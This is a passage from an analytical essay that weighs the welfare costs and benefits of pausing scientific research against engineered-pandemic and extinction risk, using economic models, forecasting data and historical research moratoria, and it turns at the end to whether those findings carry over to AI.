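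His baseline leaves out part of the value of escape. Clancy stops counting when the present era ends, and so drops the later years of people who are alive only because the danger came late. The simple formula can put those years back. Of the 2 percent yearly chance that the era ends, Clancy attributes 1.6 points to transformative AI. Suppose AI always brings a remedy when it comes, and that life then continues at today's level with a yearly discount of only 0.4 percent, which makes the future after the remedy worth 250 years of present welfare. The value of a year's postponement is then multiplied by

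$$1+\frac{0.016}{0.004}=5$$

and rises from five days to about 26. If AI brings a remedy only half the time, and the other half of the cases still count for nothing, the value is 15 days. These results depend on a guess about life after a transformation that nobody can describe. The direction is plausible, though. A powerful AI could soon make the discoveries that a pause had held back, but it couldn't bring back people who had died.

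If the danger eventually ends, how long it lasts matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it begins in year 15, that a remedy ends it in year 20, and that each year in between carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five years is 59 percent. A one-year pause that delays only the onset leaves four dangerous years and raises that chance to 66 percent. If the pause delays only the remedy, there are six dangerous years and the chance falls to 53 percent. If it delays both equally, the chance stays at 59 percent and the dangerous period starts a year later. So a pause looks better the less the remedy depends on the research being paused.

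### Racing to safety

There is some evidence that science produces its own remedies. Clancy cites data showing that in 2008, spending by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, roughly followed the number of deaths across 107 categories of disease. Its institute for infectious diseases received large funding increases in the 1980s, after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. The response to Covid-19 was larger still. Researchers started more clinical trials than its potential death toll would predict, based on the pattern for other diseases, and about 5 percent of new scientific papers published after May 2020 were about it.

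The forecasting tournament supports the same conclusion. After Clancy removes the effect of AI and other upheavals, the experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 percent of humanity rises from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.13 percent. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 percent for the same periods. Clancy admits that nobody knows how much of the drop the forecasters credit to science. The historical examples also measure effort, which doesn't always produce a cure. There is still no AIDS vaccine more than four decades after the disease appeared. If the danger is as large as the experts think and science can still affect its timing, Clancy gives even odds that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction.

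He argues that faster science would shorten the time of perils if its beginning and end advance at similar rates. This holds for a lasting increase in the pace of research, but a single extra year of science, gained before the danger begins, brings both dates forward by a year and leaves the length of the period unchanged. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause before the danger begins needn't lengthen the period.

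Economic growth may shorten the dangerous period in another way. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) modelled an economy that can direct innovation towards consumption or safety. A poor society puts nearly everything into consumption, and the danger grows with the economy. As people get richer, they value their lives more compared with extra consumption and shift resources to safety until the danger starts to fall. Risk therefore follows an inverted U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner presents the idea without mathematics in Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, and a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) explains the main step, which is that faster growth moves society along the curve sooner and so reduces the area under it, the cumulative risk. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the paper, faster growth raises the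 danger at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run.

Popular versions of the result tend to omit a condition. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

### When does acceleration lower the total risk?

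The economist Philip Trammell later joined Aschenbrenner and they rebuilt the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin without any policy. They assume that the hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, which makes it state risk. The cumulative hazard $X$ is then

$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

where $A_0$ is today's level and $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Each level contributes its danger multiplied by the time that civilisation spends there. Moving twice as fast halves the time and therefore the contribution. If the sum is finite, civilisation may survive for ever, with probability $e^{-X}$, and acceleration raises that probability. If the sum is infinite, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration can't make long-run survival any less likely. Stagnation at any level with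 some danger is fatal in the end. Returning to the technology of 1924, they point out, would mean going through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Why should the danger ever fall? Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

Here $A$ is also the most society could consume, and $x$ is the share it does consume. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly danger rises with technology, and $\beta$ sets how strongly restraint reduces it. They assume that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so a society that held consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become safer.

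At first the planner sets $x$ to 1 and lets the danger rise. Later, another percent of consumption adds little to utility, while a catastrophe would destroy more utility than before, so the planner starts to cut $x$. Permanent survival is possible only if the danger then falls fast enough, which requires utility to be more curved than the logarithm. With log utility, which Clancy uses, the danger eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, and yearly risks of that form still add up without limit. Whether permanent survival is possible therefore depends on the curvature of utility, which economists normally estimate from how people save, work and take risks.

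In a numerical example with 2 percent growth, utility somewhat more curved than the logarithm and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, the danger peaks about 25 years from now and the probability of surviving for ever is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this probability by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause at today's level lowers it by less than 0.07 points. Permanently halving the growth rate would double the time spent at every level and reduce the probability of survival to about 42 percent, or lower if people spent less on safety because they expected a poorer future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make a clear graph, so the figures are not a forecast, but they show that the model is a much stronger argument against a lasting slowdown than against a short pause.

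If the danger comes from each new development, the result is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, which corresponds to step risk. They multiply the hazard by $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress and $\zeta$ is how strongly the hazard responds to it. When $\zeta$ is 1, each step carries the same risk however quickly it comes, so without a policy response, faster progress leaves total risk unchanged. When $\zeta$ is above 1, each step is more dangerous if it comes faster, so acceleration raises total risk.

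An optimal planner responds to the faster pace with more safety measures. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below a higher threshold, which is 5 in the numerical example. But this assumes that a single sacrifice protects against all the experiments under way. Monitoring waste water for new viruses meets this assumption, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their paper is not a thorough study.

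They also give a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose safety improves with time, however fast technology grows, so that the hazard is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology. If technology grows as the square root of $1+t$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Acceleration is fatal in this case because the dangerous technology arrives sooner but the protection does not.

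Other critics doubt that wealth brings safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports his objection that Aschenbrenner's original model ties danger to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, and it does treat technology itself as dangerous. But it still relies on consumption, because people must be able to give some up in exchange for safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a harder problem in 2019. Countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that fear doesn't go away when people get rich. The model leaves this fear out, since its planner has no enemies.

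The assumption that a planner chooses $x$ perfectly is strong even without rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite other researchers who think present policy is far from optimal. They also deny that the paper is a case against regulation, since a main reason growth makes society safer in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

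The conclusion also depends on the criterion. Clancy adds up discounted welfare, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens. Acceleration that raises the danger for 50 years and lowers it for the following thousand can be good by their criterion and still be bad for most people now alive.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a more careful claim than its 2024 version, which called the conflict between growth and survival "typically illusory". It concludes that total risk is lowest at some growth rate, which is typically above zero and may easily be high. Speeding up development towards that rate increases consumption without adding to total risk, but going beyond it can make development less safe. The argument also depends on some risky technology already existing, because standing still would otherwise be perfectly safe. In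 this framework, a one-year pause shortly before a new danger begins therefore does little harm, apart from delaying benefits and adding a year of exposure to whatever older dangers remain.

For AI, much depends on whether safety can keep up with capability. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a richer society can buy protection immediately by consuming less. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety knowledge grows at a limited monthly rate even if the company devotes all its computing power to it, so capability can grow faster than protection no matter how much the company is willing to spend.

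## How does the answer change when the danger could end civilisation?

In Clancy's main model, whatever comes after the present era doesn't affect the comparison. But it matters if an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, because people can enjoy the next era only if they survive this one, and each additional year in the time of perils adds to the risk that they won't.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagines that faster science lets somebody make a virus that kills 99 percent of the population. This happens a year before the expected arrival of an AI that could have countered the virus, and nobody ever builds the AI.

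### How likely is extinction?

The forecasting tournament behind Clancy's other risk figures also covered extinction, which the organisers defined as the human population falling below 5,000. After removing the effect of other upheavals, Clancy puts the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01 percent based on the superforecasters' estimates and 1.43 percent based on the biosecurity experts'. He assumes that nobody could make such a pathogen today, so all the risk falls after the onset. Spread over the six decades that remain, it comes to about 0.0002 percent a year for the superforecasters (0.00016 before rounding, or 1 in 625,000) and 0.02286 percent for the experts (1 in 4,375).

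The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 143 times the superforecasters', while their estimates of a person's yearly risk of death differ by a factor of 18. The experts expect engineered pandemics about seven times as often during the time of perils. On the experts' numbers, 3.9 percent of those pandemics would end in extinction, compared with 0.2 percent on the superforecasters' numbers.

Both estimates are uncertain. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by an engineered pathogen was 0.1 percent before the tournament and 0.01 percent after it, and few people have practice distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. The forecasts may also be too low for Clancy's purpose, because he wants the risk to include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and they count such a collapse only if it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

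### A break-even worked through

With extinction included, the value of carrying on with a year of science becomes

$$V_{\text{research}}-V_{\text{pause}}=B-d_x\,\frac{1-p}{1-p(1-d_x)}\,V^*$$

$B$ is the gain Clancy had already calculated from income, health and the ordinary danger. $d_x$ is the yearly risk of extinction after the onset, $p$ is the 98 percent chance that the present era lasts another year, and $V^*$ is the value of everything after the era. The fraction is the chance that, once the time of perils has begun, the era ends before a pandemic ends humanity. Even with the experts' figures, it is about 99 percent, because the era's expected length in the model is only about another 50 years. The loss from the extra year is therefore slightly less than $d_x$ times $V^*$.

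Take the experts' forecasts and Clancy's preferred model, where a dollar of science returns 48 times as much as the same dollar given to someone who earns \$50,000. The world spends \$357 billion a year on science, so the total gain in wellbeing is

$$B=48\times\frac{357\text{ billion}}{50{,}000}\approx 343\text{ million units}$$

Eight billion people at 2 units each produce 16 billion units in a year. The gain is 0.0214 of that, or about eight days of life for each person. Against it stands the extra chance of losing the future:

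$$0.0002286\times\frac{0.02}{0.020224}\approx 0.000226$$

which is about 1 in 4,400. The two sides are equal when the future is worth $0.0214/0.000226$, or about 95 years of present welfare. If it is worth more than that, the pause is better.

| Forecast used | Health model | Break-even value of the future, in years of present welfare | The same, if better science also lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
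| Superforecasters | Baseline | 90,964 | 106,681 |
| Superforecasters | Preferred | 18,967 | 22,246 |
| Biosecurity experts | Baseline | 472 | 553 |
| Biosecurity experts | Preferred | 95 | 111 |

Ninety-five years is not much, since Clancy's baseline expects about 94 years' worth of welfare from the rest of the present era alone. The result also varies considerably with the assumptions. Clancy's forum summary of his first version, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, gives a threshold of 400 years, calculated before he allowed for the decades that technology takes to spread around the world. If the superforecasters had kept to their earlier 0.1 percent, their figure in the preferred model would be about 1,900 years instead of 19,000.

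Clancy makes two simplifications that affect the 95-year break-even. He starts the extinction risk immediately, although the main model puts its onset 15 years away and gives the era a 26 percent chance of ending before then. Correcting this alone would raise the break-even to about 130 years. The preferred model also keeps births fixed, so it leaves out people who would have been born before the era ends if extinction had not prevented it. Counting them as well brings the break-even back down to around 85 years, by a rough calculation.

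### Can better science make up for the extra year?

The last column of the table covers a case where better scientific institutions bring the danger forward by a year but also reduce it. An extra year adds about 2 percent to a dangerous period that lasts 50 years on average. Better institutions must therefore cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent to leave the chance of survival unchanged. Clancy assumes a cut of 0.26 percent, which offsets only about an eighth of the added risk, and the break-even values rise by about 17 percent.

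In an appendix, Clancy gives reasons why science might do better than this. New technology is expensive at first, so governments and large companies get it years before small groups do. Most people don't want mass death, so those who do will usually belong to small groups. Suppose that capabilities grow by a fraction $g$ a year, that small groups lag $k$ years behind, and that shares $s$ and $o$ of new capabilities are useful for defence and attack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then

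$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^k$$

With a lag of 20 years, raising growth from 2 to 3 percent improves the ratio by 22 percent. If AI gave small groups immediate access to half of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for, the ratio would improve by only about 8 percent, and if it gave them access to all of them, the ratio would not improve. The argument also holds only if growth is permanently faster, because a single extra year of science leaves the ratio unchanged.

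He also argues that capable institutions respond better in a crisis. Clancy cites research by Robert Tucker Omberg and Alex Tabarrok, who compared countries' 2019 pandemic preparedness scores with how they fared during Covid-19. Almost none of the scores predicted success. Countries with more trust between people, more interest in science or more capable governments did somewhat better, but those results depend on which other factors the researchers control for. Clancy calls this modest evidence, and we can learn little from it about viruses designed to kill.

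### What is the future worth?

Clancy leaves the choice of $V^*$ to the reader but offers some points of comparison. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he expects a population of around ten billion to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Such a future would easily meet the experts' thresholds but might not meet the superforecasters'. Greater wealth also raises the value of the future, though less than proportionally. With log utility, a year in which everyone is ten times as rich as today is worth $2+\ln 10$, or about 4.3 units, instead of 2. Ten thousand such years would be worth about 21,500 years of present welfare, enough to favour the pause in the preferred model even on the superforecasters' forecast.

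Another approach is to choose a discount rate. Suppose that the population stays constant, income grows by 1 percent a year, and future wellbeing is discounted at a constant rate. The future is then worth 95 years of present welfare at a rate of 1.4 percent, and 19,000 years at about 0.05 percent. Clancy compares these rates with two that people use. Tom Davidson used 0.2 percent in a report for Open Philanthropy, which by Clancy's formula makes the future worth about 1,750 years. The lowest rate in the American government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis was 1.1 percent, which makes it worth about 130. At either rate, the pause is worthwhile if the experts are right and the preferred model holds, but far from worthwhile if the superforecasters are right.

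Without discounting, remote possibilities dominate the expected value. Clancy imagines a one in a trillion chance that people settle the galaxy, multiply a billionfold and last for billions of years. Even then, the expected value is at least a million years of present welfare, which is more than any threshold in the table.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published Mike Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* and Gregory Lewis's *Evaluation 3*, both formal reviews of Clancy's report, in November 2024, and Clancy's response that December. A long online argument under Clancy's forum summary was mostly about discounting. One reader pointed out that at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, people 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of present civilisation, because a year of welfare 10,000 years away would have a weight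 of about $2\times10^{-44}$. Others replied that nobody then could have predicted how their choices would affect us, and that a discount rate is a simple way to allow for this ignorance.

That reply works for most policies, but less well for extinction, which, as the critic answered, is one of the few events whose effects we can be confident will last. Still, the objection applies only partly to Clancy's model, because the 2 percent rate covers only the present era and the reader may set $V^*$ as high as they like. It does apply to the step where he uses constant rates to judge whether a value of 19,000 years is reasonable.

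A constant discount rate also gives the wrong answer for someone who isn't sure which rate is right. Suppose a person thinks 2 percent and 0.05 percent are equally likely to be right. By Clancy's formula, the future is worth about 60 years at the first rate and 22,000 at the second, for an average of about 11,000. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 145 years. Almost all of the 11,000 comes from the low rate, so even moderate doubt about discounting strengthens the case for the pause.

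The same critic thought that 100,000 years of present welfare was an easy target, because a population 10,000 times today's would reach it in ten years. Another participant objected that this takes a particular ethical view for granted, on which adding more happy people makes the world better in proportion to their number. Many philosophers reject that view, and it does much of the work here. (A person-affecting view removes most of $V^*$.)

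### Safety, speed and the end date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the undiscounted view in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* and concludes that safety matters far more than speed. If people could one day settle much of the universe, every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction wastes them all. Delaying a billion-year future by one year loses only a billionth of it, so one extra percentage point of survival is worth ten million years of delay. By this arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it improves the odds of survival by more than one in a billion. In Clancy's model, such a pause improves them by about 1 in 625,000 on the superforecasters' forecast and 1 in 4,400 on the experts'.

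But does a pause make extinction less likely, or does it only move it to a later date? Toby Ord, also a philosopher, takes up this problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, where the value of bringing progress forward depends on whether humanity's end comes forward with it. Let $v(t)$ be the value of year $t$ and let the end come at time $E$. If all progress happens a year sooner and the end stays where it was, the total changes by

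$$\int_E^{E+1}v(t)\,dt-\int_0^1 v(t)\,dt$$

If progress comes a year sooner and civilisation still ends on the same date, people skip a year at today's level and gain one at the most advanced level civilisation ever reaches. If the end also comes a year sooner, they lose the year at today's level without gaining the more advanced one.

A pause reverses both results. Suppose life at the end would be ten times as good as it is today. A one-year pause loses nine years' worth of present welfare if the end date is fixed, for example by an asteroid, and gains one year's worth if progress brings the end. With these invented numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if there is more than a 90 percent chance that progress brings the end.

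In Clancy's case, unlike both of these, a pause delays the danger but not the escape from it. If the pause delayed both by a year, the extinction term would disappear from his formula, however much the future was worth.

### Whose forecasts?

The threshold is either 95 or 19,000 years, depending on which group's forecasts are right. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, for the same reasons as with the ordinary risk. The link between predicting others' forecasts well and seeing less danger is even stronger among the experts. The experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1.1 percent, while the worst put it at 32 percent.

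Clancy also cites a study by David Rhys Bernard, who asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true result. As Clancy says, this is very different from forecasting catastrophes over a century. He accepts that experts may know of dangers that superforecasters have never heard of, but argues that the tournament gave the experts months to explain them. That assumes the experts felt free to do so, and a careful biosecurity expert might not want to describe in detail on an online forum how someone might kill everyone.

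Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He combines this with his even odds that the danger still depends on new discoveries and that faster science wouldn't reduce it. The chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction is then

$$0.25\times0.5\times0.5=0.0625$$

or about 6 percent. He accepts that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he declines to work this out, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience.

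If there is a 6.25 percent chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right and a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters' is, a year of science adds about 1 in 65,000 to the chance of losing the future. The expected gain from that year is about 0.03 years of present welfare, so the break-even point is roughly 2,000 years. Anyone who expects civilisation to last longer than that at today's level, and who doesn't discount, should therefore prefer the pause even on Clancy's odds. This calculation treats the cases where faster science reduces extinction risk as neutral. If the reduction in those cases is as large as the increase in the others, most of the added risk cancels and the break-even point goes back above 20,000 years.

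Clancy advises treating faster science and lower risk from new technology as separate goals, with a different policy for each. He compares this with climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while it subsidises renewable energy. This is sensible if there are ways to reduce the danger without slowing the research. Clancy believes there are, but he leaves their study to others.

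## What happened when risky research was paused before?

In Clancy's model, a one-year pause delays research by exactly one year. Scientists then resume at their old pace, without making up the lost year or suffering lasting damage from the interruption. Nobody has stopped all science, so this assumption has never been tested directly. But governments and scientists have restricted particular fields, mostly in biology, and accidents have shut down individual laboratories. Economists have measured how some of these interruptions affected later research.

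### Stem cells after 2001

The best-measured case was a limit on funding, imposed for ethical reasons. Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could use private or state money for new lines. Many still saw the policy as a setback, because the previous administration had been preparing to fund the field more freely and mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines.

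In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated what American scientists would have published without the restriction. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted how many American and foreign papers cited them each year. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields began growing quickly after American discoveries in 1998, and scientists couldn't easily move between them. A general trend, such as the growth of Asian science, should affect both fields alike, but the policy restricted only stem-cell research. If American work fell further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy is the likely cause.

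American output of papers was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant and yearly output had more or less returned to normal, but no later surge made up for the missing papers.

The August announcement can't explain much of the decline in 2001, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election may have discouraged researchers before any policy existed. If so, research can slow before a pause officially begins, and a model that counts losses only from the official date will understate them.

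Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace federal money with donations. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about \$50 million for it by 2006. Its researchers kept separate laboratories for work the government wouldn't fund. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that.

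By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The United States accounted for 34 percent of the world's 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after the first major one, in November 1998. A share calculated up to 2010 therefore mostly reflects the years after 2003, when Furman and colleagues also find a recovery. Their annual estimates are the better guide to the early years.

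Vakili and colleagues also show where the work moved. American states provided \$250 million for the field in 2007, and California and Massachusetts came to produce 42 percent of the country's papers. Little of the state money had arrived when the recovery began in 2004, so it can't explain how the recovery started. Nearly 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors, most often from countries with permissive rules. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

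The restriction also changed what scientists worked on. Moon and Cho (2014), as summarised by Vakili and colleagues, studied the creation of new cell lines, which Bush had refused to fund. American scientists' share of this work fell by about 6 percent relative to their share of the field as a whole. Scientists in permissive countries shifted towards it, and from 2002 to 2005 their share of this work was almost 18 percent higher than their share of the field.

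Stricter rules seem to have had larger effects. Ten countries, including Germany and Japan, limited embryonic stem cell research by law or through strong social norms. Together they produced 28 percent of the world's papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but only 11 percent of those on embryonic ones. Some of that difference may reflect what their scientists wanted to study anyway.

### When a laboratory burns down

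A funding limit leaves scientists' equipment in place, but Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, examined what happens when scientists lose it. They identified about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America without hurting anyone. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 scientists elsewhere who had similar careers and publication records.

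After the event, the affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, about 0.6 fewer each year. The gap was still there 15 years later. It was roughly 28 percent for papers in the top 5 percent by citations and 14 percent for those in the bottom half. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories were not damaged showed no decline, and neither did those who lost less than \$100,000 worth of equipment, so shock or bad publicity probably wasn't the cause.

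Scientists who lost only things they could buy again, such as standard instruments, had at most a dip in the first two years. The lasting decline came from losing materials and equipment that scientists had developed themselves. In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Heads of older laboratories often turned to new topics after such a loss and recovered, perhaps because what they lost had already become obsolete.

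A 16 percent decline over 15 years adds up to 2.4 years of output, so a brief interruption can lose much more work than would have been done while it lasted. A pause differs from a fire, though, because scientists who expect to resume can keep their freezers running and their animals alive if somebody keeps paying for it. Other laboratories may also take over the questions that a damaged one has to drop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite the economist Fabian Waldinger's research on German and Austrian universities, where departments recovered from Allied bombing but not from the loss of their scientists. This suggests that a pause does the most lasting harm if people leave the field.

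### Three pauses over safety

Unlike the stem-cell policy and the accidents, three other pauses were meant to prevent a catastrophe, but researchers have measured much less about them.

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The request covered experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or join their genes to those of animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed rules in June 1976. Some experiments had to wait longer than the seven-month pause because the rules required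 weakened bacterial strains that nobody had developed yet.

The pause produced both rules and a new form of protection. NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Much of that evidence came from work done after the pause ended. No study seems to have measured how much research the pause held back or how much danger it removed.

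The next pause followed experiments in 2011 that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. During that time, the American government issued rules for reviewing research that someone could misuse. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, but those who depended on American funding had to wait for the government to decide its conditions, which it published the following month. Again, nobody appears to have measured the effect on research or on risk.

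A voluntary agreement was possible partly because the field was tiny. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) cites the virologist Michael Imperiale's estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities.

On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped releasing money for some of this research. According to HHS, the federal health department, the pause covered studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread between mammals through the air. In a briefing for Congress, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, Shea (2014) reported that the main funding agency had sent letters about 18 grants or contracts to at least 14 institutions. By comparison, the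 agency issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. Its officials could exempt work urgent for public health or national security.

The government meant to finish writing a new policy in less than a year, but it took three. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 (Scharping, 2017, *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*). New rules sent certain proposals to a specialised government committee.

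Shea called the impact of the pause unclear and listed three possible harms: delayed results, researchers leaving the field and work moving to countries with weaker rules. The NZ Herald reported that the virologist Troy Sutton, who had just completed bird flu studies when the pause began, told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, and opened his own laboratory in 2017. No study seems to have checked how many researchers left, and with only 18 grants or contracts involved, a statistical comparison like the one that worked for stem cells would be difficult.

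A wider pause began in 2025, when the Trump administration told agencies to suspend research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The policy that followed in July 2026 bans federal funding for such research on any pathogen and replaces earlier rules, including those from 2017, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky experiments, fears that the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict in practice. If officials stop the wrong projects, the benefits of that research are lost without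 any gain in safety.

### From missing papers to lost years

To use these cases in a welfare model, one has to convert them into years of lost research. A simple formula, made up for this purpose, is

$$L=\sum_t\left(\sigma s_t-a_t\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of the world's research that the restriction covers, $s_t$ is the fraction of that research missing in year $t$, and $a_t$ is the extra research that others do as a result, as a fraction of the world's normal yearly output. Clancy's pause covers all research for one year, so $\sigma$ and $s_1$ are 1, every other $s_t$ and all the $a_t$ are zero, and $L$ is one year. After a pause, $s_t$ becomes negative for a while if scientists catch up, and stays above zero if the pause does lasting damage.

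The shortfalls under the stem-cell policy from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.9 years of American output, if each year counts equally. The United States produced about a third of the world's papers in the field, so the world lost at most about one year of research. The real loss was probably smaller, because part of the gap between American and foreign scientists may reflect extra work abroad. Furman and colleagues report no statistically significant change in worldwide output compared with RNA interference, but with only 16 core papers they could easily have missed a moderate change.

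When research moves abroad, a national restriction does less harm, but its pass-through also falls, so it delays a danger less. Moon and Cho's results give reason for concern, because the work that the policy targeted moved the most. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of benefit and danger. A year with half as many papers might still include the one discovery that matters, or the drop might delay that discovery by several years.

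The lasting losses after laboratory accidents, however, suggest that a pause could lose more research time than it lasts. Suppose a worldwide one-year pause caused one laboratory in ten to lose materials developed over many years. Applying the average decline that Baruffaldi and Gaessler found for 15 years would raise the total loss from 1 year of research to about 1.24 years. A government could avoid much of this extra loss by paying to maintain cell lines, animals and instruments during the pause.

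Modellers should also allow for a pause lasting longer than planned. The influenza researchers' pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year, and the American government's was planned for one year and lasted three. People who pause research until they agree on rules don't know how long that will take, and a pause that is worthwhile at one year may not be at three.

All three safety pauses came with new rules, but that doesn't prove the pauses were necessary to get them. Shea points out that the government had usually dealt with the possible misuse of biology by issuing guidance while research continued. A model should therefore count only the protection a pause adds or brings forward, and only for as long as that protection lasts. The government, for example, replaced its 2017 rules within nine years.

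The pauses' effect on safety is even harder to establish, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen looks the same whether or not a pause prevented it. The biosecurity experts in the forecasting tournament put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity at about 0.18 percent a year before 2030. If the same rate had applied from 2014 to 2017, the total chance without the funding pause would have been about half a percent. So even if the pause removed the danger entirely, there would almost certainly have been no such pandemic without it.

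Researchers could instead compare how often smaller events, such as infections among laboratory staff or pathogens found outside secure storage, occur before and after new rules. This would give some evidence about accidents but little about deliberate misuse, since people may not try to turn published knowledge into a weapon until years after it appears.

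## Which findings carry over to AI, where benefit and risk come together?

Clancy deliberately left AI out of his report. He explains in a footnote that large companies lead AI research, while universities still make most of the fundamental advances in biology. Applying his results to an AI pause requires checking each of his assumptions, because some fail in ways that make a pause look worse and others in ways that make it look better.

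### From universities to companies

Clancy's figure for the income lost in a pause depends partly on how often patents cite scientific papers, and no similar record exists for AI systems that companies haven't built yet. Part of the reasoning does carry over, because businesses could keep finding new uses for existing AI systems during a short pause, just as inventors could keep working through existing science.

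The 74-year wait for benefits is much too long for AI. An AI company can sell a new system soon after training it, which removes most of the 20 years between a discovery and the technology based on it. The other 54 years, the time technology takes to spread around the world, may shrink less. The economists Comin and Mestieri, whom Clancy cites, found an average adoption lag of 44 years across countries and technologies. New technologies now reach countries sooner than they used to, but may then take longer to spread among the people there.

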